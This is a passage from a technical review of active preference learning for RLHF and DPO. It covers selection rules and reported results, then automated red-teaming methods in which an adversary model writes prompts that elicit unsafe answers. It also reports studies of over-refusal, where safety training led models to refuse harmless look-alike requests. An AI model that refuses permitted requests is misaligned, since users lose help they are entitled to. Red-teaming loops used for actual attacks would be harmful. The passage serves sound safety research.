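When two responses are nearly tied, the gap |r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)| is small, so the Bradley–Terry probability that either one is preferred is close to 50%. If the two responses really are equally good, each label is a coin flip, and collecting more labels won't change that.

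The table shows how the three can disagree, using made-up numbers and an ensemble of two reward models.

| Prompt | Two responses | Policy entropy | Probability that the first wins, by model | U | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name for a cat | "Milo" and "Oscar" | High | 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 |
| A nurse's question about lethal doses | An answer and a refusal | Low | 95%, 5% | 0.49 | 0 |
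| A story about a lighthouse | A finished story and one that breaks off | High | 95%, 95% | 0 | 2.9 |

Selecting by entropy would favor the cat and the lighthouse, and selecting near-ties would favor the cat and the nurse. Only the ensemble's disagreement picks out the nurse's question alone, where a label would help show which reward model is wrong. (Reward spread is different again, because it can be large even when every score is certain.)

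An ensemble only estimates epistemic uncertainty. If its members share a pretrained base, they may agree and all be wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward-model uncertainty, found that the model's size and initialization mattered most. It suggests that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modeling.

### Active Preference Learning

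Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, developed an early acquisition function for DPO. It uses the policy's implicit reward from the DPO derivation, written r̂(x, y), so it needs no separate reward model. In their experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, each cycle went like this:

1. Draw 2,048 prompts at random from the pool.
2. Sample two responses to each from the current policy.
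3. Score each pair by the gap in implicit reward, |r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)|.
4. Send the 128 pairs with the largest gaps to the judge, GPT-4.
5. Add the labeled pairs to those from earlier cycles, reset the policy to its initial weights, and train it on all of them with DPO.

A hybrid version adds a first step that draws 8,192 prompts, estimates the entropy of each from eight responses, and passes the 2,048 with the highest entropy to the second step.

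Muldrew and colleagues call the gap a measure of certainty, and their method favors large gaps over near-ties. They reason that a large gap is a confident prediction, and that training has the most to correct when such a prediction is wrong. For a gap of 2, the factor σ(−margin) that scales a DPO update is 0.88 if the policy ranked the pair wrongly and 0.12 if it ranked the pair correctly.

The argument is incomplete, because a near-tie has a factor of 0.5 whichever response wins. If the policy ranks a fraction q of the large-gap pairs wrongly, their average factor is 0.88q + 0.12(1 − q), which is above 0.5 only if q is above one half, meaning the policy ranks these pairs worse than chance. The selected batches did contain many confident errors, but the method more likely succeeded because responses with very different implicit rewards also differ more in content, which makes their labels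 clearer and each update more informative.

The experiments used two models of about 800 million parameters, one completing movie reviews in a positive tone and the other summarizing Reddit posts. The table gives win rates averaged over nine runs, against the initial model for reviews and against human-written summaries for posts.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Implicit-reward gap | Both |
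|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Selecting by the implicit-reward gap raised the win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points. It made little difference in the first batch because the policy is then identical to the reference model and every gap is zero. The review model did about as well with 512 selected labels as with 768 random ones, a reduction of a third. Selecting by entropy alone gave win rates within two points of random selection, and adding entropy to the gap helped only on reviews. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the gap without entropy.

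Saving labels this way requires generating more responses. Choosing 128 pairs of summaries from 2,048 takes 4,096 responses, or 32 per label, compared with two per label for random selection. The hybrid version needs about 65,000 more responses to estimate the entropies. Muldrew and colleagues also retrain from the initial weights after every batch, which makes sense only if labels cost much more than computing time.

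### The same approach on newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) tested the hybrid version in online DPO with newer models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B). The prompts were harmlessness and helpfulness prompts from Anthropic's preference data and general instructions from UltraFeedback. The judges were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver), and three sizes of GPT-5. Each setting had three runs with different random seeds, and each run made 625 updates on 64 pairs each.

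They measured each policy's win rate against the model before DPO and its change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The table shows some of their results.

| Prompts | Judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
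| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Helpfulness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Active selection did not consistently raise the win rate. Random selection had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of prompts, judge and policy. It was ahead in all six comparisons with GPT-5 judges, by 3 to 19 points. With the full GPT-5 as judge, the policy trained with active selection was no better than the model before DPO.

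Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds on a single GPU, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

The clearest benefit was protection against collapse. On harmlessness prompts with the Beaver or DeBERTa judge, Gemma-2B lost about 10 points of accuracy on average under random selection, but almost none under active selection. Results varied greatly across the random runs, which suggests that some collapsed and others did not. In one collapse with the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B's average response length had fallen from 206 characters to zero by step 500, yet the win rate was above 70%.

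This protection didn't extend to UltraFeedback prompts. With the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average under both methods. The Llama policy in the last row of the table lost accuracy only with active selection. Each average covers three runs, so one collapse can change it by several points. A better judge is probably a more reliable safeguard, since Gemma-2B didn't collapse on the harmlessness prompts with either Skywork or GPT-5-mini.

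Oh and colleagues suspect that modern pretrained models need so little steering that almost any sample of their own responses is informative enough. Selection may instead matter most when labels are scarce, as Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768 labels, while Oh and colleagues trained on far more pairs. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because in the earlier experiments, as the number of labels grew, the advantage over random selection shrank on reviews but grew on summaries.

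The negative result covers only one acquisition function and models of at most 7 billion parameters. That function combines the policy's entropy with its implicit reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether the epistemic uncertainty of a separate reward model would work better.

### Avoiding near-duplicate prompts

When a team labels prompts in batches, choosing those with the highest disagreement score U can make a batch redundant. If an ensemble disagrees about one summary of a Reddit post, it probably disagrees about other summaries of the same post. The team scores every candidate before it receives any of the batch's labels, so the top of the ranking can fill up with versions of one question, and labels after the first few add little.

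In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) address this with a method called BAL-PM, which adds a diversity term to the disagreement:

$$\text{score}=U(x,y_1,y_2)+w\left[\log D(x)-\frac1d\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\right]$$

A language model turns each prompt x into an embedding, a list of d numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together. D(x) is twice the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbor among all the prompts, both labeled and unlabeled, so it is large in sparse regions. n(x) is the number of already selected prompts within a distance of D(x)/2 from x. The weight of the diversity term is w, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.

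BAL-PM fills a batch one pair at a time. The disagreement scores stay fixed within the batch, but the counts change after every selection. The first selection near a prompt lowers the bracketed term by 1/d, the second by 1/(2d) and the third by 1/(3d). A prompt in a crowded region therefore scores lower each time the method selects one of its neighbors, while an isolated prompt keeps its high score. The distances never change, so a team can compute them once.

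Melo and colleagues trained an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model, using about 93,000 existing human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Selecting prompts by the ensemble's disagreement alone did no better than random selection on held-out Reddit data, and only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct, compared with nearly all of them under BAL-PM. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on Reddit, and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, a kind of text missing from the training pool. The reduction in labels on Reddit was about the same with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

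The pool may exaggerate the benefit because it had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, with six to seven comparisons for each. An online round that uses each prompt once has no exact duplicates to avoid, although it may still have many similar prompts, such as hundreds of requests for cover letters. Melo and colleagues also warn that nonsensical prompts may look isolated and get high scores. They measured only how well the ensemble predicted preferences and did not train a policy with it.

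### When random selection misses an unusual prompt

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that random selection can fail badly when a team has fewer labels than prompts. They assume that the reward is linear, r(x, y) = φ(x, y)·θ\*, where φ is a known list of features and θ\* is an unknown vector that the labels have to reveal. Each of N prompts has two responses, and the first is always better. Let z be the difference between the features of the first and second response. The proof then goes as follows:

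1. For N − 1 ordinary prompts, z = (1, 0). For one unusual prompt, z = (−1/2, √3/2). The true vector is θ\* = α(1/2, √3/2), so the first response is better by α/2 on every prompt.
2. A team draws T prompts uniformly at random and labels them. The probability that it never draws the unusual prompt is (1 − 1/N)ᵀ.
3. Set α = 2 log(N − 1). Each label is then correct with probability 1 − 1/N, so all T labels are correct with probability (1 − 1/N)ᵀ.
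4. If both of these happen, every label favors the first response on an ordinary prompt. The vector of length at most α that fits these labels best is (α, 0), because it puts all its length in the one direction that the data cover.
5. On the unusual prompt, this estimate gives the first response a score α/2 lower than the second, so the learner picks the worse response.

The probability of this mistake is at least (1 − 1/N)²ᵀ, which is at least 1 − 2T/N. With N = 1,000 prompts and T = 50 labels, the learner gets the unusual prompt wrong with probability at least 0.9.

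The theorem concerns the worst prompt. In this example, the learner loses log(999) ≈ 6.9 units of reward on the unusual prompt and nothing on the other 999. If users send all 1,000 prompts equally often, the average loss is only about 0.007. A team could reasonably ignore the problem unless it aims for good worst-case performance.

The proposed remedy, Active Preference Optimization (APO), labels the prompt and pair with the highest value of

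$$b_t(x,y,y')=\sqrt{z^{\top}H_t^{-1}z},\qquad H_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}\sigma'(z_s\!\cdot\hat\theta_t)\,z_s z_s^{\top}$$

Here θ̂ₜ is the current estimate of θ\*, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive constant. The matrix H_t records the directions in which the team already has labels, giving more weight to pairs with uncertain outcomes. A pair gets a high score when its responses differ in a direction that earlier labels did not cover.

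This works very well on the example. With λ = 1 and the simpler matrix from Das and colleagues' experiments, which omits the σ′ weights, every prompt starts with a score of 1. After one label on an ordinary prompt, the ordinary prompts' scores fall to 0.71 and the unusual prompt's only to 0.94, so the rule chooses the unusual prompt next. If both labels are correct, the estimate then equals θ\* exactly, which 50 random labels usually fail to achieve. The rule succeeds because the features show that the prompt is unusual, and it would not favor a prompt whose features hid this.

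With T labels, APO guarantees with high probability that the loss on the worst prompt is at most proportional to d√(κ/T), ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of θ\*. Here d is the number of features, and κ is the largest possible value of 1/σ′, which is enormous when some preferences are nearly certain. Halving the bound takes four times as many labels. For a θ\* as long as the one in the example, κ is about a million, so √(κ/T) is still 141 after 50 labels, although the loss can never exceed 6.9. The guarantee therefore describes how performance improves with many labels, but it is too loose to be useful with few.

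Das and colleagues tested a batch version of APO on movie reviews and on dialogues from Anthropic's preference data, with simulated preferences. On reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of the pairs, selected by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. Policies trained with APO's reward models beat those from random selection by 60% to 40% on both tasks. The dialogue test favored active selection because Das and colleagues made over half of the training pairs near-ties, so that random selection would probably do badly.

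### Near-ties or large gaps

The APO score comes from optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing measurements. G-optimal design reduces the largest uncertainty of any prediction, and D-optimal design shrinks the whole region of plausible values for θ\*. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that both spend labels on questions whose answers are already clear. Suppose the gap between two responses lies somewhere between 2 and 6, and the gap between two others lies between −0.5 and 1. The first interval is wider, but it leaves no doubt about which response is better. They therefore subtract the estimated gap ĝ from half the interval's width, c:

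$$\text{score}=c-|\hat g|$$

The first pair scores 2 − 4 = −2 and the second 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the second ranks higher. The rule favors near-ties, but only when the reward model is also uncertain about them. If many labels have shown that "Milo" and "Oscar" are equally good names, c is small and the score is low.

Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than a G-optimal one. Suppose d kinds of comparison share no information, and one has a small true gap ε while the others have a gap of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a G-optimal rule needs d/ε² labels to rank every pair correctly, while theirs needs d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200. But half of the 200 go to a comparison that people would decide 52.5% to 47.5%, and a policy would lose very little by getting it wrong.

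In Zhao and Jun's tests on Anthropic's human-labeled comparisons, reward models trained with their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained with random selection, APO, D-optimal design or two other rules. D-optimal design did well early but then fell behind, while plain near-tie selection started slowly and caught up. The reward models trained with Zhao and Jun's rule also chose better responses from sets of eight, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy, so they did not test how a better reward model would affect one.

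Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by training policies. For each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, 30 language models wrote a response, and an ensemble of reward models estimated each response's score and its uncertainty. A selection rule then picked two responses for a judge, Qwen3-235B. One of their two new rules, DeltaUCB, chooses the pair with the largest plausible gap. If u₁ and u₂ are the half-widths of the intervals around the two estimated scores, it maximizes

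$$(\hat r_1-\hat r_2)+(u_1+u_2)$$

Like Zhao and Jun's rule, DeltaUCB favors uncertain pairs, but it adds the estimated gap while their rule subtracts it. The second new rule, DRTS, draws a random plausible score for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws new scores and picks the response with the lowest.

The table gives gains in percentage points over the starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. The policy column shows the average gain on four tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness after DPO training. RewardBench 2 tests a reward model trained on the same pairs.

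| Rule for choosing the pair | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two probably good responses (DTS) | 2 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Qwen3-32B preferred over Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +12.0 | +33.9 |

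Choosing the most uncertain comparison produced a worse policy than choosing at random. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB worked better than training on 60,000 random pairs. Repeat runs of the selection gave somewhat smaller average gains (11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB), but these were still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

Most of this advantage seems to come from the size of the quality gap. Preferring a large Qwen model's response to a tiny one's, without any judging, worked best for the DPO policy. But it did poorly for reward models and with two other training algorithms. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the pairs. Active selection was useful because it found large gaps while still drawing on all 30 models.

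The results for reward models are harder to reconcile. DeltaUCB produced the best reward model in one study and a rule that favors near-ties did so in the other, but neither study tested the other's rule. The difference may come from the tests, since Zhao and Jun's test pairs came from the same collection as their training pairs, and a model trained on close comparisons has an advantage on a test with many of them.

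*ActiveUltraFeedback* also doesn't show that choosing prompts helps, because it applied every rule to the same prompts. In an online round, all the responses come from one policy and usually differ much less in quality than responses from 30 models of different sizes. A rule that selects for large gaps then has less to choose from, which may partly explain why Oh and colleagues found no benefit.

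### When targeting pays

None of these studies puts a price on a label, but they differ greatly in what a label requires.

| Study | What it selects | What one label requires |
|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Prompts and responses together | A GPT-4 comparison, after generating at least 32 responses |
| Oh and colleagues | Prompts, then response pairs | A reward-model score for each response, or a GPT-5 comparison |
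| Melo and colleagues | Prompts and existing pairs together | A human comparison, already in the dataset |
| Das and colleagues | Prompts and response pairs together | A simulated comparison |
| Zhao and Jun | Prompts and existing pairs together | A human comparison, already in the dataset |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Responses only | Scores from a large model for two responses, after generating 30 |

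Suppose targeting reduces the number of labels a team needs by a fraction s and adds g in computing costs to each label it still buys. If a label costs c, targeting saves money when (1 − s)(c + g) < c, or

$$c>\frac{1-s}{s}\,g$$

With BAL-PM's 33% saving in labels, each label has to cost at least about twice as much as the extra computing per label for the method to break even. With a 5% saving, each label has to cost at least 19 times as much as that computing.

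Oh and colleagues found that targeting gave no consistent saving in labels, and without one it loses money whatever a label costs. If it did save labels, the 20-fold slowdown they measured would matter less when people provide the labels. The extra 172 seconds per cycle would cost about 19 cents at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. Even if a cycle produced only one label, cutting the number of labels by a third would pay for itself once a comparison cost more than about 40 cents. An expert who reads two long answers costs far more than that, and a reward-model score costs far less.

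In the 60,000-prompt case, the reward model already scores all 320,000 responses in a round, so the team doesn't need to predict which labels will be useful and can choose pairs by their actual score gaps. For training the policy itself, random prompts are a sensible default, perhaps with a filter for difficulty.

Targeting is more promising for the human labels that keep the reward model accurate. Suppose the team can afford 1,000 human comparisons per round. It could train a small ensemble on top of its reward model, measure the ensemble's disagreement on pairs the policy has already generated, and select 800 using that disagreement and a diversity term like BAL-PM's. This requires almost no extra generation. Random selection is also most likely to miss unusual prompts when the labeling budget is small compared with the pool, as it is here. The other 200 pairs should still be chosen at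 random, because pairs chosen for being uncertain can't give a fair estimate of the reward model's accuracy. The random pairs may also reveal mistakes on which the whole ensemble agrees.

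## Covering rare harmful requests

If one request in 10,000 is of a particular harmful kind, a random round of 20,000 prompts contains two of them on average, and about 13.5% of the time it contains none. A team worried about 50 equally rare kinds can expect a round to miss about seven of them. Two prompts also have little effect on training, since they appear in at most two of the round's roughly 156 updates. Yet a service that answers ten million requests a day receives about 1,000 of that kind.

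If the team reserves 2% of the round for this kind of request, it gets 400 prompts every time.

### Quotas and importance weights

This is called stratified sampling. The team divides the pool into groups, or strata, and draws a set number of prompts from each. It works only if each stratum contains enough prompts. If one in 10,000 prompts is a certain kind of request, the 60,000-prompt pool would hold about six of them. Filling 400 places would mean using each one about 67 times in a single round, so the team has to find or write more.

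Finding rare harmful requests in user traffic is hard when nobody has labeled the traffic. Bai and colleagues tried a detector that needs no harmful examples. It records a model's internal activations on ordinary requests for help and scores a new prompt by how far its activations are from those. With the largest model, a random prompt from their harmfulness data scored higher than a random ordinary one about 85% of the time, and about 94% of the time once the detector had seen ten harmful examples. These figures overstate how useful the detector would be when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the detector catches 70% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In a million requests, it would flag 70 harmful ones and about 50,000 harmless ones. A judge would then read roughly 700 flagged requests to find each harmful one, compared with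 10,000 requests without the detector.

A quota makes the round unlike real use, and the textbook correction is an importance weight. If kind k makes up a share p_k of users' requests and q_k of the round, the weight is w_k = p_k/q_k. Multiplying each prompt's loss by its weight gives an average gradient of

$$\sum_k q_k\,w_k\,g_k=\sum_k p_k\,g_k$$

where g_k is the average gradient for kind k. The right-hand side is what a random draw gives on average. In the example, the weight is 0.0001/0.02 = 0.005, so the 400 prompts together count as two. The team still gains something, because every round now contains the same small push, averaged over 400 different requests, where random rounds would sometimes contain none and sometimes five. But the push is as weak as before, and the team has paid for 400 prompts' worth of responses and labels.

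So a team that wants the quota to change the policy should leave out the weights, or at least make them much milder. With an unweighted 2% quota, the team treats a mistake on this kind of request as about 200 times as serious as a mistake on an ordinary one. That is easy to defend for instructions that could kill people, but not for tasteless jokes.

### Confident failures

It is tempting to let the policy's uncertainty pick the harmful prompts. Random selection can miss an unusual prompt, as Das and colleagues' lower bound shows, and active learning is supposed to fix that. But uncertainty scores are a poor guide to the worst failures. Suppose a policy can only comply or refuse. If it complies with a dangerous request half the time, the entropy of that choice is 0.69. If it complies 99% of the time, the entropy is 0.06, even though it now does nearly twice as much harm. Selection by entropy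 would favor the first case by a factor of twelve. (Over full responses, a policy that always complies may still score high if its wording varies.)

Classifying each response directly as harmful or not avoids the problem. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took 5,000 harmful prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, sampled 64 responses to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had three safety classifiers vote on every response. The model never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of the prompts, sometimes gave one to 2,388, and always gave one to 5.

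They dropped those five because the method trains the model on its own safe responses, and it had produced none for them. Five in 5,000 is a small loss for a model that has already had safety training, but the loss could be large early in training, when the policy complies with most harmful requests.

Rare failures are also easy to overlook. Among the easier half of the 2,388 prompts, 39% produced exactly one harmful response in 64. With only eight responses per prompt, a prompt that fails at that rate would produce no harmful responses 88% of the time.

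### Writing new prompts against the current policy

A team can have a second language model write harmful prompts, rather than search for them, and keep the ones that elicit harmful responses from the current policy. This method, called automated red-teaming, suits training in rounds because prompts that worked against an earlier policy may be useless for training the current one.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, ran four rounds of it at Meta. They started with a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had learned to follow instructions but had little safety training, and with 1,700 harmful prompts written by people. Each round had four steps:

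1. The adversarial model writes new prompts similar to those that succeeded in the previous round.
2. The policy answers them.
3. One reward model scores the answers for safety and another scores them for helpfulness.
4. Prompts with unsafe answers become training data for the adversarial model. Answers that are both safe and helpful become training data for the policy.

The table gives the share of answers that the safety reward model judged unsafe.

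| Test prompts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held out from the human-written set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness test | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Newly written by the adversarial model | not run | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The bottom row shows why the prompts need to change. After two rounds, the policy was much safer on fixed tests but still failed on almost a third of the prompts written against it. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because too few new prompts succeeded to provide enough training data, and they suggest bringing in human red-teamers at that point.

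Human raters found that violations on the held-out prompts fell by about half, from 17.2% to 8.0%, while the reward model measured an 85% drop. The same reward model had chosen the training data, so it was bound to overstate the improvement. Helpfulness on ordinary questions that did not resemble harmful ones fell by 3 to 4% between the first round and the last.

MART trains its policy with supervised fine-tuning, so it uses unsafe answers only to improve the adversary. In the first round, the policy gave too few safe answers, so Ge and colleagues generated more by adding a safety instruction to the prompt, then trained the policy to answer that way without the instruction. An online DPO team could use the same method to build preference pairs for prompts that its policy always answers unsafely, with the answer generated with the instruction as the preferred response and the answer generated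 without it as the rejected one.

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, trained both models with PPO, alternating between 200 steps for the policy π and 400 for the adversary μ. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-R_{\mathrm{div}}(x)\Big]$$

where r is the probability that a classifier rates the response safe, and R_div is higher for prompts unlike the adversary's earlier ones in wording and meaning. The adversary therefore looks for prompts that are both damaging and new. On Anthropic's red-teaming prompts, ordinary RLHF left 10.9% harmful answers. Training against the adversary without the diversity term left 9.3%, and adding the term left 4.5%. Most of the benefit came from variety, since an adversary without the term settles on one pattern and the policy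 learns to block that pattern.

This objective does not discourage refusal, so a policy that declined every request would presumably do very well on it. Zheng and colleagues' main results do not include a test on harmless requests.

### Self-play with harmless prompts included

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) addresses this with Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender, updating as it plays. Training starts from 26,000 seed prompts, half harmful and half benign, and the attacker rewrites each one without changing its intent. The defender loses if it gives a harmful answer to a harmful prompt or refuses a benign one, so it can't win by refusing everything.

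They also prove that at equilibrium the defender is safe on every prompt. Refusing earns a reward of zero, so the defender can always guarantee at least zero. If some prompt led to a harmful response, which earns a negative reward, the attacker would switch to that prompt, so the two would not be at equilibrium. The proof assumes a correct judge and an attacker that can write any prompt. A real attacker that must preserve the intent of its seeds can't do that, so the proof gives little assurance of safety on subjects missing from the seeds.

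Training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on fixed prompts reduced harmful answers on the hardest test from 74.2% to 50.5%, and self-play reduced them to 37.2%. On another test, self-play had no advantage (10.6%, against 10.4% with fixed prompts). The model complied with 99.2% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones before training, 98.8% after training on fixed prompts and 96.9% after self-play. Not counting an extra supervised stage that both methods can use, self-play took 44 to 48% longer than training on fixed prompts.

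*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdvGame, a version for online DPO that is the closest match to the loop described here. A separate attacker model writes two versions of each seed prompt, the policy answers each version twice, and a judge compares the answers. For harmful seeds, the judge prefers the answer that better steers the user toward something safe. For benign seeds, it prefers the more compliant answer. The attacker earns its reward by making the policy mistake harmful prompts for benign ones, or the reverse. Paulus and colleagues didn't simply reward the attacker for bad answers, because it could then win by provoking gibberish.

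The comparison covers both methods. WildJailbreak and DAN are collections of prompts meant to get past safety training. The last column uses harmless prompts from WildJailbreak that resemble the harmful ones.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, DAN | Compliance with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.3% | 98.4% |
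| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 58.6% | 49.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 32.3% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvGame | 6.4% | 42.0% | 69.9% |

AdvGame's tradeoff looks very good for Qwen, but it made Llama refuse nearly a third of the look-alikes, even though training included benign seeds. Self-RedTeam's result for Llama also varies with the setup. Liu, Jiang and colleagues measured 93.6% compliance in their own experiments, but 52.8% when they removed the model's usual private reasoning before answering. Including harmless prompts is not enough on its own to prevent over-refusal.

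Paulus and colleagues also tested how much a trained attacker matters. With an attacker that had learned only the required format, Qwen's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. But having the judge score responses one at a time instead of comparing them side by side raised the rate to 30.8%, and sampling from the latest policy instead of a running average of recent ones raised it to 49.5%. Fresh adversarial prompts are worth having, but a team with an unreliable judge or unstable training should probably fix those problems first.

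### Harmless look-alikes

The clearest evidence on look-alikes, harmless prompts that resemble attempts to get past safeguards, comes from Gupta and colleagues. They fine-tuned models either on harmful prompts alone or on harmful prompts alternated one for one with look-alikes. They used the model's own safe answers to the harmful prompts and its own helpful answers to the look-alikes. "Hardest" means the half of the usable harmful prompts on which the model failed most often.

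| Training prompts | Harmful answers, 8B | Look-alikes refused, 8B | Harmful answers, 3B | Look-alikes refused, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest harmful | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Hardest harmful and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random harmful and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Training on harmful prompts alone made the models refuse almost anything that looked suspicious. It also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on ordinary requests from 4.5% to 32.0%. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones lowered that rate to 14.3%. It also reversed much of the increase in refusals of these look-alikes, though neither model returned to its original rate.

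Gupta and colleagues present the hardest half of the prompts as better than a random half because it leaves fewer harmful answers, but it also causes more refusals. For the larger model, choosing the hardest prompts avoids 2.8 harmful answers per hundred harmful requests and adds 19 refusals per hundred harmless look-alikes. If users sent equal numbers of both, that would be about seven unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer avoided. Users probably send far more look-alikes than real attacks, so the actual ratio may be much higher. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm is, and a team that tests only harmful prompts can't measure the added refusals. Liu, Jiang and colleagues report an extreme case in which a competing method called LLM-LAT nearly eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, while compliance on a test of harmless prompts fell from 92.4% to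 0.4%.

Good look-alikes are harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, and there are several ways to write them. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a loop in which one model rewrites a prompt until a safety-trained model refuses it, and a stronger model then checks whether the prompt is actually harmful. If it is, the first model revises it. The result is a harmless prompt that at least one model has refused. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) writes prompts in pairs on a single topic, one asking for facts, history or explanation and the other for something like propaganda or incitement. These pairs help when a model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because the topic no longer predicts the right answer and the policy has to rely on what the user wants done.

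*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers a way to test how far over-refusal spreads. It rewrites text that triggers refusals in three ways, each further from the original: a paraphrase, a version with one element missing, and a version that keeps very little. Running the policy on all three would show whether it refuses only text close to the harmful request or also text that has little in common with it.

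### The safety share of the mix

Published recipes differ widely in how much safety data they use. Liu, Jiang and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and benign seeds. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) used two benign prompts for each harmful one in its safety training sets. Llama 2-Chat, according to Ge and colleagues, needed about ten times as much helpfulness data as safety data. These ratios are not directly comparable because the first two describe dedicated safety training, while Llama 2-Chat's describes the training of a general assistant, where most of the data is unrelated to safety.

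Bai and colleagues systematically varied the share of harmlessness data, but for reward models. They trained each one on 42,000 comparisons, moving from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Reward models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, so a model trained only on helpfulness usually scored the more harmful answer higher. Between the extremes, large models were far less sensitive to the mix than small ones. They were also less sensitive to the weight on harmlessness. A tenfold increase in that weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

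This suggests that a rough guess about the mix is good enough for a large reward model, as long as both kinds of prompt are well represented, but it may not be good enough for the policy. Bai and colleagues' early policies learned to refuse too readily, because refusing is easier to learn than helping, and they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. Bai and colleagues also blame the labels. Their crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the data showed what to avoid. It contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, and more prompts of the same kind would not have supplied them.

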